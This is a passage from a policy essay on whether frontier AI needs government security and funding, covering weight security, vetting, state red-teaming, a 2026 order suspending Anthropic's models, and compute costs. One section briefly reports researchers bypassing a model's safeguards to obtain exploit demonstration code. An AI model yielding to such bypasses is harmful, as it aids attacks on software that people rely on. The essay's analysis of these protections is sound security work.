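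Whether secrecy helps a company stay ahead depends on how much it slows the company's research and how far a rival would fall behind by working alone. Suppose that secrecy slows the company's research by 10 percent, and that without secrecy the rival would steal every advance immediately. Over two years, the company loses 2.4 months of progress. If the rival would have fallen six months behind by working alone, the company is now 3.6 months ahead instead of level. If the rival would have been only two months behind, the rival overtakes the company. With a 25 percent slowdown, even the six-month lead disappears.

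The most important number is therefore how far behind a rival would be without stealing, which depends partly on how fast it rediscovers things. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat rediscovery as part of an insight's shelf life and do not include it in their list of disagreements. They note that some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others perhaps for years, and they leave each company to judge the shelf life of its own insights. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, similarly concluded that controls on the spread of AI in general can buy time but may not contain it permanently.

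The objection is weak against ISL1 and ISL2, which barely slow anyone down, but much stronger against applying ISL4 or ISL5 to everything a company knows. A company could reserve those higher levels for a few insights that rivals seem unlikely to find soon and use ISL2 or ISL3 for the rest. But it would have to identify those insights early, before researchers discussed them in open channels or took them to another employer.

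## Which protections only a government can supply

ISL5, RAND's top level of secrecy for research, is open only to people with a government clearance. Companies cannot issue clearances, so no company can reach that level by itself. According to Premise 3, companies also cannot supply other protections against the most capable states by themselves. This could be because the law reserves a power to the state, such as arresting a spy, or because only a state has the means, such as files on foreign intelligence officers. In either case, the government could supply the protection and still let the company's managers decide what to build and release.

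### Background checks

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the toughest vetting its task force thinks a private employer can carry out. The company can check applicants' disclosure forms only against sources it may lawfully use. People in moderately sensitive jobs have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those with more access also have to give notice of travel, and custodians of the weights accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Even so, the draft's first open question is whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5.

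Suppose a foreign intelligence service spends two years preparing an engineer to apply for a job. The service will have made sure that the engineer's criminal record, credit history and references are clean. An intercepted message or a defector's account might expose the engineer, but those are in intelligence files that a private investigator can't search.

A company that copied the government's rules for screening employees could break the law. Federal law bars most private employers from requiring lie detector tests. An employer also generally can't refuse to hire a permanent resident for not being a citizen, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

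Government vetting also has drawbacks. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) reports that a standard government check can take months or even years. Investigators go through criminal and financial records and may interview friends and relatives, and some applicants take a polygraph test. By some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, so it might be impossible to complete checks on many of the people a project would most want. Nevo told Tschirhart and Stockton that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the weights, so the strictest rules could apply to small groups. This approach helps less with protecting research knowledge, because many more employees need it.

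The SL5 paper mentions three ways to involve the government. A company could take on classified contracts, which would let it put staff through the ordinary clearance process. Agencies could share information with the company, for example by warning it about a particular applicant. Or Congress could pass a law giving AI companies access to government background checks.

Nuclear power is a precedent for the third option. Private companies run most American nuclear plants, but federal rules require them to vet anyone who can enter sensitive areas without an escort. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission passes these workers' fingerprints to the FBI. Nevo cites the commission's rules as a model for exceptions to employment law. He proposes that CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most federal background checks, design a process for AI staff that doesn't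 slow hiring too much.

Gekker and colleagues also call for vetting adapted to sensitive AI work, but it did not make their experts' list of the ten most important areas. Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports came second on that list, so the experts apparently thought the government had more urgent uses for its secret information than screening job applicants.

### How defense contractors already do it

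Private companies have worked under government security rules for decades. The National Industrial Security Program covers more than 10,000 American sites where contractors handle classified information, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency supervises most of them. A company can join only if a government agency or a contractor already in the program sponsors it because it needs classified information for a particular job.

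DCSA then examines who owns and controls the company. The company's senior manager and the employees in charge of security and insider threats need clearances. The company nominates other staff who need access, and the government investigates them, pays for the investigations and decides who gets a clearance. Normally only American citizens qualify. Afterwards the company has to train its staff, report suspicious contacts and submit to inspections. If it fails badly, the government can withdraw its clearance and its classified work.

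Foreign ownership doesn't automatically exclude a company from classified work. The British arms manufacturer BAE Systems does such work through an American subsidiary, under an agreement that limits what the parent company can see and decide. Similar arrangements could matter to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both taken money from foreign state funds.

The company keeps its shareholders and managers throughout, and it can sell other products to anyone the law allows. The program is the best evidence that strict government security is compatible with private management. It would need changes to cover frontier AI because it protects classified information. Under the executive order on classification, an official can classify information only if it belongs to the government, comes from work done by or for the government, or is under government control. A model that a company trained with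 its own money normally meets none of these conditions. The government could contract for the model, or Congress could create a category like the one for nuclear weapons data, which the law treats as secret even if a private citizen produced it.

The citizenship rule would also be much more disruptive at an AI company than at a shipyard. The company could probably manage if the rule covered only the few people who handle weights, but applying it to everyone who knows valuable research methods would exclude a large part of the workforce.

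### Secret warnings

A company can monitor its own systems, buy reports from security firms and share information with competitors, but it sees an operation only when the attackers reach something it monitors. An intelligence agency may learn of the operation earlier, while the attackers are still choosing whom to recruit or which supplier to compromise.

The government can provide this protection fairly easily by clearing a few people at each company and briefing them. Nevo wants the intelligence agencies to collect information specifically on threats to AI systems, issue regular and emergency reports, and speed up clearances for key people in industry. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose a center under the Department of Homeland Security where agencies and AI developers would exchange warnings and incident reports. The federal AI Action Plan already calls for a center with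 a similar name, but Banerjee and Aarne object that it would focus on infrastructure operators that use AI and leave out the companies that develop AI.

A security chief who receives a secret warning may not be allowed to explain it to the engineers who have to act on it. Government agencies also sometimes keep software flaws secret because they want to exploit them abroad, so a company can't count on hearing about every flaw its government knows of. Both problems would remain if the government owned the company, although it would then be easier to get the engineers security clearances.

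### Counter-espionage and prosecution

A company that suspects an employee can search its own records, dismiss the person and sue. It can't tap the employee's phone at home, follow a foreign intelligence officer around the world or arrest anyone. If it traces stolen data to a server abroad, American law forbids it from breaking in and deleting the files.

The FBI and the intelligence agencies can provide these protections to a private company without helping to manage it. In the Ding case, for example, the stolen secrets were Google's commercial property, and prosecutors used the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Aschenbrenner was right that companies can't threaten employees with prison on their own authority, but the state already makes that threat on their behalf.

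Prosecution has limits. Convicting Ding doesn't recover the stolen files, and hackers who work for a foreign government from inside that country will probably never face an American court. To deter them, a government needs other threats, such as sanctions or retaliation. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the top priority, and no company can carry out such a strategy.

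### Armed defense

Companies may hire armed guards, as nuclear plant operators do, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests those guards with a mock assault at least every three years. Yet federal rules don't require a nuclear plant to be able to withstand an attack by an enemy of the United States. The military remains responsible for defending against such an attack, even in the most heavily guarded civilian industry.

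An AI data center would need the same division of labor. Guards can stop burglars and probably a small armed group, but not commandos, missiles or a swarm of drones. Private companies are not allowed to jam or shoot down even a single drone. The government could station forces nearby, or let a company build on a military base, as the Special Competitive Studies Project suggested. Nevo would make the Defense Department responsible for the physical security of the most protected sites, and adds that employees who could undermine security single-handedly may eventually need special protection.

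Soldiers can guard a building without deciding what runs inside it. But a company on a military base depends on the government as its landlord, and may find it hard to refuse the government's requests.

### Testing by a state's own hackers

AI companies can pay specialist firms to test their defenses by attacking them. These firms don't have a state's stock of zero-days, and they can go only so far in bribing, deceiving or burgling a client. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems with the methods a foreign state would use, including physical break-ins. In some exercises, the attackers would start with an employee's credentials, to test the defenses against insiders. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

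Banerjee and Aarne propose that intelligence agencies try to break into the companies' infrastructure while private machine learning specialists try to corrupt models. The specialists would work on copies of the training systems, since an attack on a real training run could ruin it and waste millions of dollars of compute. The pilot would start with one or two volunteer companies, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year, the government could make participation compulsory for developers that hold large federal contracts or that it designates as critical infrastructure.

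The precedent is Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which an NSA team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. It showed that the defenses were inadequate and led to the organization that eventually became Cyber Command.

These tests could also show how a top-priority operation would fare against a well-protected site, which RAND's scores don't measure. But the agency would learn exactly how to break into the company's systems, a serious concern for a firm with customers in other countries.

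### A national security sprint

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* combines most of these protections in one program lasting two to three years. The National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate it. Much of the work consists of giving companies technology that the government already has or can develop:

- The NSA and CISA would share their methods for finding weaknesses in large bodies of code.
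- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that important programs behave as intended.
- Agencies would release or license techniques against hardware tampering, some of which they have so far kept to themselves.
- The Commerce Department would trace the supply chains of AI hardware and software, and the government might stockpile critical components.

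The most expensive part is the pilot and full-scale data centers. CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and testing, would first study their feasibility with the Defense and Energy Departments. Either Defense or Energy could then lead construction. Nevo estimates that the full-scale sites would need "tens of billions in funding" but gives no figure for the rest of the program. The government would own these sites, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

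Nevo aims to make SL5 available without requiring anyone to adopt it immediately. Companies could use the results voluntarily, or the government could pay or order them to do so. The individual measures would also be useful without the overall program. Nevo, who led RAND's work on SL5, thinks an SL5 site is unlikely without government support but doesn't propose that officials direct the research.

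### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also decide who may use or work on a model, as the Trump administration did in June 2026 with a company it neither owned nor ran.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, it received a letter ordering it to suspend access to the models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

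The government was worried about misuse. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards that got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists asked the government to withdraw the order, arguing that Anthropic's Mythos models were good at such tasks but "not uniquely good".

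The Commerce Department began lifting the order on June 26, when it cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, which it called "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Tech Policy Press quotes a passage that also exempted those organizations' foreign employees. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work.

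The legal basis is uncertain, partly because the government had not published the order, as Just Security noted. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the Commerce Department was probably relying on export rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual public procedure. Weights fit these rules fairly well, since they are technology that can be transferred. But a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law was inadequate.

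The order would have been a crude protection against theft. It sorted people by nationality, so it excluded trusted foreign researchers and did nothing about disloyal Americans. Rozenshtein warned that such rules could drive away foreign talent and bar some of the people needed to fix a model's problems. A law could instead let officials exclude specific people they had reason to suspect.

The order is better evidence about the government's power. The government needed only a letter to stop a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Afterwards, Anthropic promised to give agencies early access to important new models and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. An executive order of June 2 had already set up a voluntary system for vetting models for up to a month before release. Anthropic had just lost its best products for more than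 two weeks, so it may not regard that system as entirely voluntary. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that the threat of another shutdown could also complicate Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the lack of a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein similarly called on Congress to set standards and a procedure.

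### Governments are breached too

All of this assumes that the government is good at keeping secrets, and its record gives reason for doubt. One of the worst examples involves background checks. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most federal background checks, revealed that hackers had stolen investigation records on 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China. The files covered applicants' debts, drug use, foreign contacts and families. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. A government that vets AI researchers would collect the same information about them, and anyone who stole it could use it to choose whom to bribe or blackmail.

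Two years earlier, Edward Snowden had copied a huge number of secret documents from the NSA and given many of them to journalists. Snowden was an American citizen with a top secret clearance who worked for an NSA contractor. Neither the clearance system nor the contractor rules stopped the leak, and a ban on foreign nationals wouldn't have either.

A third, well-known example comes from a Senate hearing on June 11, 2026. Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". Warner said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command. If the claim were literally true, moving a frontier model onto a classified network would do little to protect it.

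The evidence supports a weaker claim. In Finley's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a test with the intelligence agencies, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. After people online began claiming that the model had hacked the NSA, the journalist whose report had spread Warner's remark stressed that the test was authorized, according to Tom's Hardware. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) reported security specialists' caution in its title, but also advised organizations to isolate their systems better and improve detection. The NSA declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell which systems were involved or how far the model got.

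Still, finding flaws in highly secure systems within hours is serious. The Next Web (2026) noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had rated Mythos substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before. A foreign state with a similar model could presumably find many of the same flaws.

Defenders of government involvement can reply that premise 3 requires only that the government have powers that companies lack, and a government whose systems have been breached can still use those powers. The Mythos test even supports part of their case, because the agencies found the weaknesses before an enemy did, which is the purpose of the exercises Nevo proposes. The NSA also changed its practices after the Snowden leaks. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, told Tschirhart and Stockton that it began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, watching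 staff for unusual behavior, and commissioning independent audits.

This reply works for warnings, prosecution and armed defense. It is weaker for vetting, because the government's help creates a new collection of files to steal. It is weakest as an argument for moving the whole project into a government agency, because the project would then depend on the same networks and clearances that have failed before. A company can also adopt the NSA's main post-Snowden remedies on its own. Anthropic, for example, already requires two people to approve access to its weights.

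### Help or control

Each protection gives the government some influence over the company, but the amount varies a great deal:

| Protection | How a government can provide it | Power it gains over the company |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Classified contracts, or a law like the one for nuclear plants | A veto over who does sensitive work |
| Secret warnings | Briefings for cleared staff | Very little |
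| Counter-espionage and prosecution | Existing agencies and laws | Very little |
| Armed defense | Nearby forces, or a site on a base | Influence over the site |
| Testing by state hackers | Agreement, contract or law | Knowledge of weaknesses, perhaps the right to order repairs |
| Restricting access | Export controls, or a new licensing law | A veto over users and releases |

The evidence supports the claim that a company needs government help to withstand the most capable states. The case is strongest for counter-espionage, defense against military attack and warnings based on secret intelligence, because a company can't get these elsewhere. It is fairly strong for vetting and testing, which companies can get privately, though the private versions are probably too weak against OC5 operations.

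The evidence does not show that the government has to run the project. Defense contractors and nuclear plants already combine private management with most of the protections in the table, and the June order shows that officials can block a release without owning anything. To support his claim that security alone makes a government project necessary, Aschenbrenner would need an example of a protection that works only when officials direct the research, and none of the proposals for SL5 contains one.

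However, companies might refuse the help because they fear falling behind competitors that do without it. A government can deal with this by making the same protections compulsory for every frontier developer, as it does for nuclear plants. Under such regulation, managers would still choose what to research.

The distinction becomes harder to maintain as the government gains more vetoes. If officials approve a company's staff, guard its buildings, test its systems and decide who may use its models, its managers have much less freedom than the contractor comparison implies. A defense contractor usually has other business to fall back on when the government withdraws a clearance, but a frontier AI company might not if its main product were under all of these rules.

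## What a frontier project costs and who can pay for it

According to premise 4, frontier AI needs more investment than private actors can or will make. People who argue about this often have different costs in mind. The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a large data center costs tens of billions, and the biggest American technology companies plan to invest hundreds of billions in 2026.

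### What the money buys

The commentator Dror Poleg uses data from the research group Epoch AI to track the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 the record was roughly ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023. The estimates cover electricity and part of the chips' price, based on how much of their working life the run uses. They exclude all the developer's work to prepare for the run.

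That preparation can cost far more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and similar work. A rival with stolen research knowledge could skip some of that work.

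A developer also has to pay its staff and serve its customers. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to training, $2.7 billion to running models for customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

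Most of this money ends up in data centers. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, has more computing capacity than any other AI data center. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its capital cost at $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts of computing equipment, rising to $58 billion for 1,531 megawatts in early 2027. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

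The table below breaks down the cost of a typical project. The construction figures are from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and the staff share is from a 2024 Epoch AI study of GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and other leading models. The electricity cost is calculated from the prices and usage Epoch AI assumes in its model of a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) site.

| Part of the project | Estimate |
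|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | $30 billion per gigawatt |
| Buildings, cooling, electrical equipment, labor and land | $14 billion per gigawatt |
| Electricity | About $590 million a year per gigawatt |
| Staff | 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a model |
| Security | No separate entry |

The staff share is probably lower now. Everything apart from compute made up only 30 percent of Anthropic's 2025 budget, and compute spending has risen sharply since then.

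Chips also need replacing every few years, so a government that built such a site would have a continuing expense. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year in full, including gradually replacing its equipment. The yearly cost would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. At $8.5 billion a year, a 100-day training run using the whole site would cost about $2.3 billion.

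### How this compares with the Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year, and NASA took about 0.8 percent at the height of the Apollo program. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the same shares of today's economy at $122 billion and $244 billion. Adjusting the original budgets for inflation alone would give much lower figures, because the economy has grown so much since.

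The 2026 capital plans of four companies are far larger. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compiles the figures from their October financial reports. The table converts these figures to shares of GDP using an estimate by the investment firm Apollo Global Management, quoted in Fortune (2026), that $646 billion is about 2 percent of American GDP.

| Spending in one year | Amount | Share of US GDP |
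|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $122 billion in today's terms | 0.4% |
| NASA, peak of Apollo | $244 billion in today's terms | 0.8% |
| Amazon, 2026 | About $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Up to $205 billion | 0.6% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | About $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | Up to $145 billion | 0.4% |
| The four companies together | About $740 billion | 2.3% |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | About $50 billion | 0.2% |

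As a share of the economy, the four plans add up to about twice the combined peak-year spending of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Even Meta, which has the smallest plan, expects to spend as large a share as the Manhattan Project did. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion in addition to the four plans.

The $740 billion includes these companies' non-AI spending on offices, warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, some of them abroad, and two of the four figures are upper limits. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses a narrower measure, investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking. This reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the AI boom. The increase alone is nearly as large as NASA's share of GDP at its peak.

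The money is also spread across many competing developers, and it pays for a great deal of computing unrelated to training frontier models. OpenAI's $50 billion is less than half of the Manhattan Project's peak-year equivalent. So the industry as a whole has outgrown the state programs people compare it with, but no single frontier developer has yet.

### Whether private investors can keep paying

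The companies' future obligations are larger still. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Bloomberg's count of more than $3 trillion in commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not begun, and $1.9 trillion is for other purchases, such as equipment and energy. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data center leases that run for up to 30 years. The total includes some unrelated items, such as content licenses and Meta's consumer devices, and leaves out existing leases and debt.

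In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all had negative free cash flow: their capital spending exceeded the cash their operations generated. Microsoft was the exception among the five biggest spenders. The other four are profitable enough to borrow a great deal, but they now depend more on lenders and shareholders to keep growing.

Lenders have been willing so far, even for a company with a short record. In November 2025, Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that investment:

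- $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years
- about $15.2 billion for five data centers, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic

Investors can lend against Anthropic's future payments under the leases, with the chips and buildings as collateral. Much of the money was in place before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, reaching more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

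In an older projection, CNAS, a Washington think tank, similarly concluded that private money alone could fund very large increases in training compute, and that only growth beyond these would exceed the limits of private companies.

If OpenAI's compute spending kept tripling every year from $50 billion in 2026, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 and $1.35 trillion in 2029, or about 4 percent of American GDP. Aschenbrenner expected spending on that scale. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he estimated that a cluster 10,000 times as powerful as GPT-4's would cost about $1 trillion. If the trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continued, the leading system of 2030 would contain only $200 billion of hardware, about as much as Amazon or Alphabet plans to invest in 2026.

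Premise 4, that private actors cannot pay, is false in the United States for now, but it could become true within a few years if the trillion-dollar forecast is right. The government might also struggle to find the money. It spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense, so paying for a trillion-dollar cluster in a single year would take about as much as the entire defense budget.

### How much compute a national project could gather

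Even if a frontier project doesn't need government investment, a government could combine the compute that competing companies have bought separately. Berg and Ho estimated how much compute would be available if the government started a project, pooled private AI resources and raised total investment to the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. They assumed ample money and political support, and neither predicted nor recommended such a project.

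They made the estimate in two ways. The first was to calculate how many chips the money could buy. They assumed that the project spent $244 billion a year for three years, four fifths of it on hardware, and that chip performance per dollar improved by 30 percent a year. If the project then used all the chips for 100 days, at 40 percent of their maximum speed and with faster, less precise arithmetic, it could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

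The other was to extend the trend in Nvidia's sales and pool the American share of the chips. By the end of 2027, this would give the project the equivalent of about 27 million H100s (the Nvidia chip analysts use as a unit of AI computing performance). They could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times as much as the largest model had used by July 2025. They thought the project would reach this scale about two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling compute would alone account for roughly one of those years, because it would give the largest project four or five times as much.

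The spending assumption is now the most outdated. In mid-2025, $244 billion a year looked like a national effort, but the four companies plan to spend three times that in 2026. A government with an Apollo-sized budget would no longer transform the market by spending, and would mostly compete with the companies for the same chips. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the effect of this extra demand on prices. The government's main advantage would now be its power to pool resources.

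The estimate of 27 million H100-equivalents has held up better. In late 2025, Epoch AI counted roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. If three quarters of them were in the United States, matching its share of the supercomputers in the 2025 study, the American stock would have to grow about 2.4-fold in two years to reach the estimate. That seems quite possible given how much companies are spending.

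Berg and Ho's estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power looks too low, partly because they applied the 40 percent utilization rate to power as well as to computation. Colossus 2, which has newer chips than the H100, has 946 megawatts for about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 23 gigawatts, three times the estimate. More efficient chips will reduce this, but probably not to 7.4 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

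A project could avoid needing that much power in one place by leaving the chips where they are and training across many sites. But the SL5 design makes this very difficult, so it would be hard for a training run to be both as large and as secure as possible.

Pooling would also take chips away from customers, whose payments the companies use to service their debts. A project that took over most American AI chips for 100 days would have to compensate the owners or let some of them default. Berg and Ho mention other obstacles, including a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of chips, and the time needed for smaller test runs before a developer can risk a huge one.

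### Countries with less money or fewer chips

Most governments have no private investors like these to rely on. A country with a $2 trillion economy would spend $16 billion a year on AI data centers if it gave them 0.8 percent of its GDP, the share the United States once spent on NASA. At Colossus 2's cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 420 megawatts a year, less than half of that site's current capacity. The country would still have to pay for researchers, electricity and replacement chips.

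*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset and China 15 percent, leaving 10 percent for everyone else. It also found that companies' share had grown rapidly while the share held by governments and universities had shrunk. In most countries, then, domestic private investors probably cannot pay for a frontier project, but that does not mean their governments can.

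China has both a rich state and large technology companies, but it can't get enough advanced chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, illustrates this shortage. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment on its roofs. From this they worked out how much power the buildings could supply to computers, then combined that figure with estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside.

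Cottier and Bye found that the Horinger site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is only 13 percent of Colossus 2. They think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

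The site has official support and enough land. Workers began clearing the ground in October 2023, after an official ceremony, and satellite images show that data centers have replaced villages. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* has the third AI building operating by August 2026, bringing the site to 170 megawatts almost three years after clearing began. SpaceX reached 946 megawatts about 16 months after clearing land.

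Electricity is not the main problem either. China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. This gap is far smaller than the one in AI chips. But Horinger uses electricity less efficiently than Colossus 2, at about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent compared with about 0.85.

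A Chinese national project could concentrate the country's chips in one place, but there may not be enough of them. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips. Cottier and Bye rate each chip at 0.76 H100-equivalents, so together they would provide about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 62 percent of Colossus 2's total.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce roughly 4 percent as much total compute as Nvidia. American export controls restrict Huawei's access to advanced chipmaking and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

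Horinger belongs to a company, so it isn't a direct test of what the Chinese state could do with its own project. But a state project would draw on the same domestic chip supply. More money could fund new chip factories, though these take years to build and depend on equipment that the export controls also cover.

### What a state can offer besides cash

In the United States, a developer with willing lenders may still have to wait for a site. Epoch AI points out that empty land can't replace a site with a large power connection, permits and an experienced builder. Anthropic and Fluidstack worked with several developers at once partly because each developer already controlled some of these. SpaceX's AI division installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster.

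Electricity makes up only about 7 percent of the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model. But a one-gigawatt site with all its equipment installed and no power would waste around $700 million a month. A government could therefore help a developer more by making federal land available, or by shortening the wait for permits and grid connections, than by offering free electricity.

Under the Defense Production Act, the American government can also require suppliers to fill certain orders first. Berg and Ho argue that the act would let a national project get gas turbines quickly or claim electricity from existing plants. Large power plants have normally taken about five years to build. The Manhattan Project used a similar priority rating, and the government invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic.

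The same power could put a developer first in line for chips, as the "DX Rating" in the U.S.-China Commission's recommendation would. This would leave fewer chips for other projects, because the total supply wouldn't grow, at least until manufacturers added capacity. Priority would therefore be most useful if the government wanted one project to move ahead of the rest of the industry.

A government can also make borrowing cheaper without lending money, by promising to cover some of the lenders' losses. Suppliers already do this for Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, promised to cover part of the loss on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest portion, $24 billion, but demanded 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not support. If Broadcom's promise explained the whole difference, it would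 save about $660 million a year on the $24 billion. The real saving is smaller, because the supported investors also get their money back first.

A federal loan guarantee would work the same way, with taxpayers in Broadcom's place. It would matter most to developers whose suppliers won't back them, since Google and Broadcom provide backing to sell more chips.

Guaranteed orders reduce the risk from uncertain demand. Lenders financed Anthropic's data centers because contracts covered years of rent, and a government could sign similar contracts for computing or access to models. Such contracts could be particularly useful for an SL5 site, which can't serve ordinary customers over the internet. If the government committed to buying a fixed amount of the site's capacity for ten years, a private developer might be able to borrow the money to build it.

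Governments already give private data center projects some support through tax breaks. Epoch AI's cost model includes no sales tax on data center equipment because most American states exempt it, and many large sites also get property tax reductions.

### Security that the market doesn't pay for

Companies with these budgets could afford much better protection than they have. When the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. The evidence therefore fits the second half of premise 4, that private actors *will not* pay, much better than the first.

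Besides the fear of falling behind competitors, the main reason for a company to underinvest in security is that most of the harm from a theft may fall on other people. The company keeps its own copy of the weights and most of its customers. Those customers can't easily see how well a developer protects its weights, so they have little reason to pay more for a careful one.

Suppose a security program costs $2 billion a year and reduces the yearly chance of theft from 20 percent to 10 percent. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion in profits, the program saves it an average of $500 million a year, so a company that considers only its own interests won't fund it. If the theft would also do $50 billion of damage to the rest of society, the program saves an average of $5.5 billion a year in total, and the public would gain even if the government paid the entire bill.

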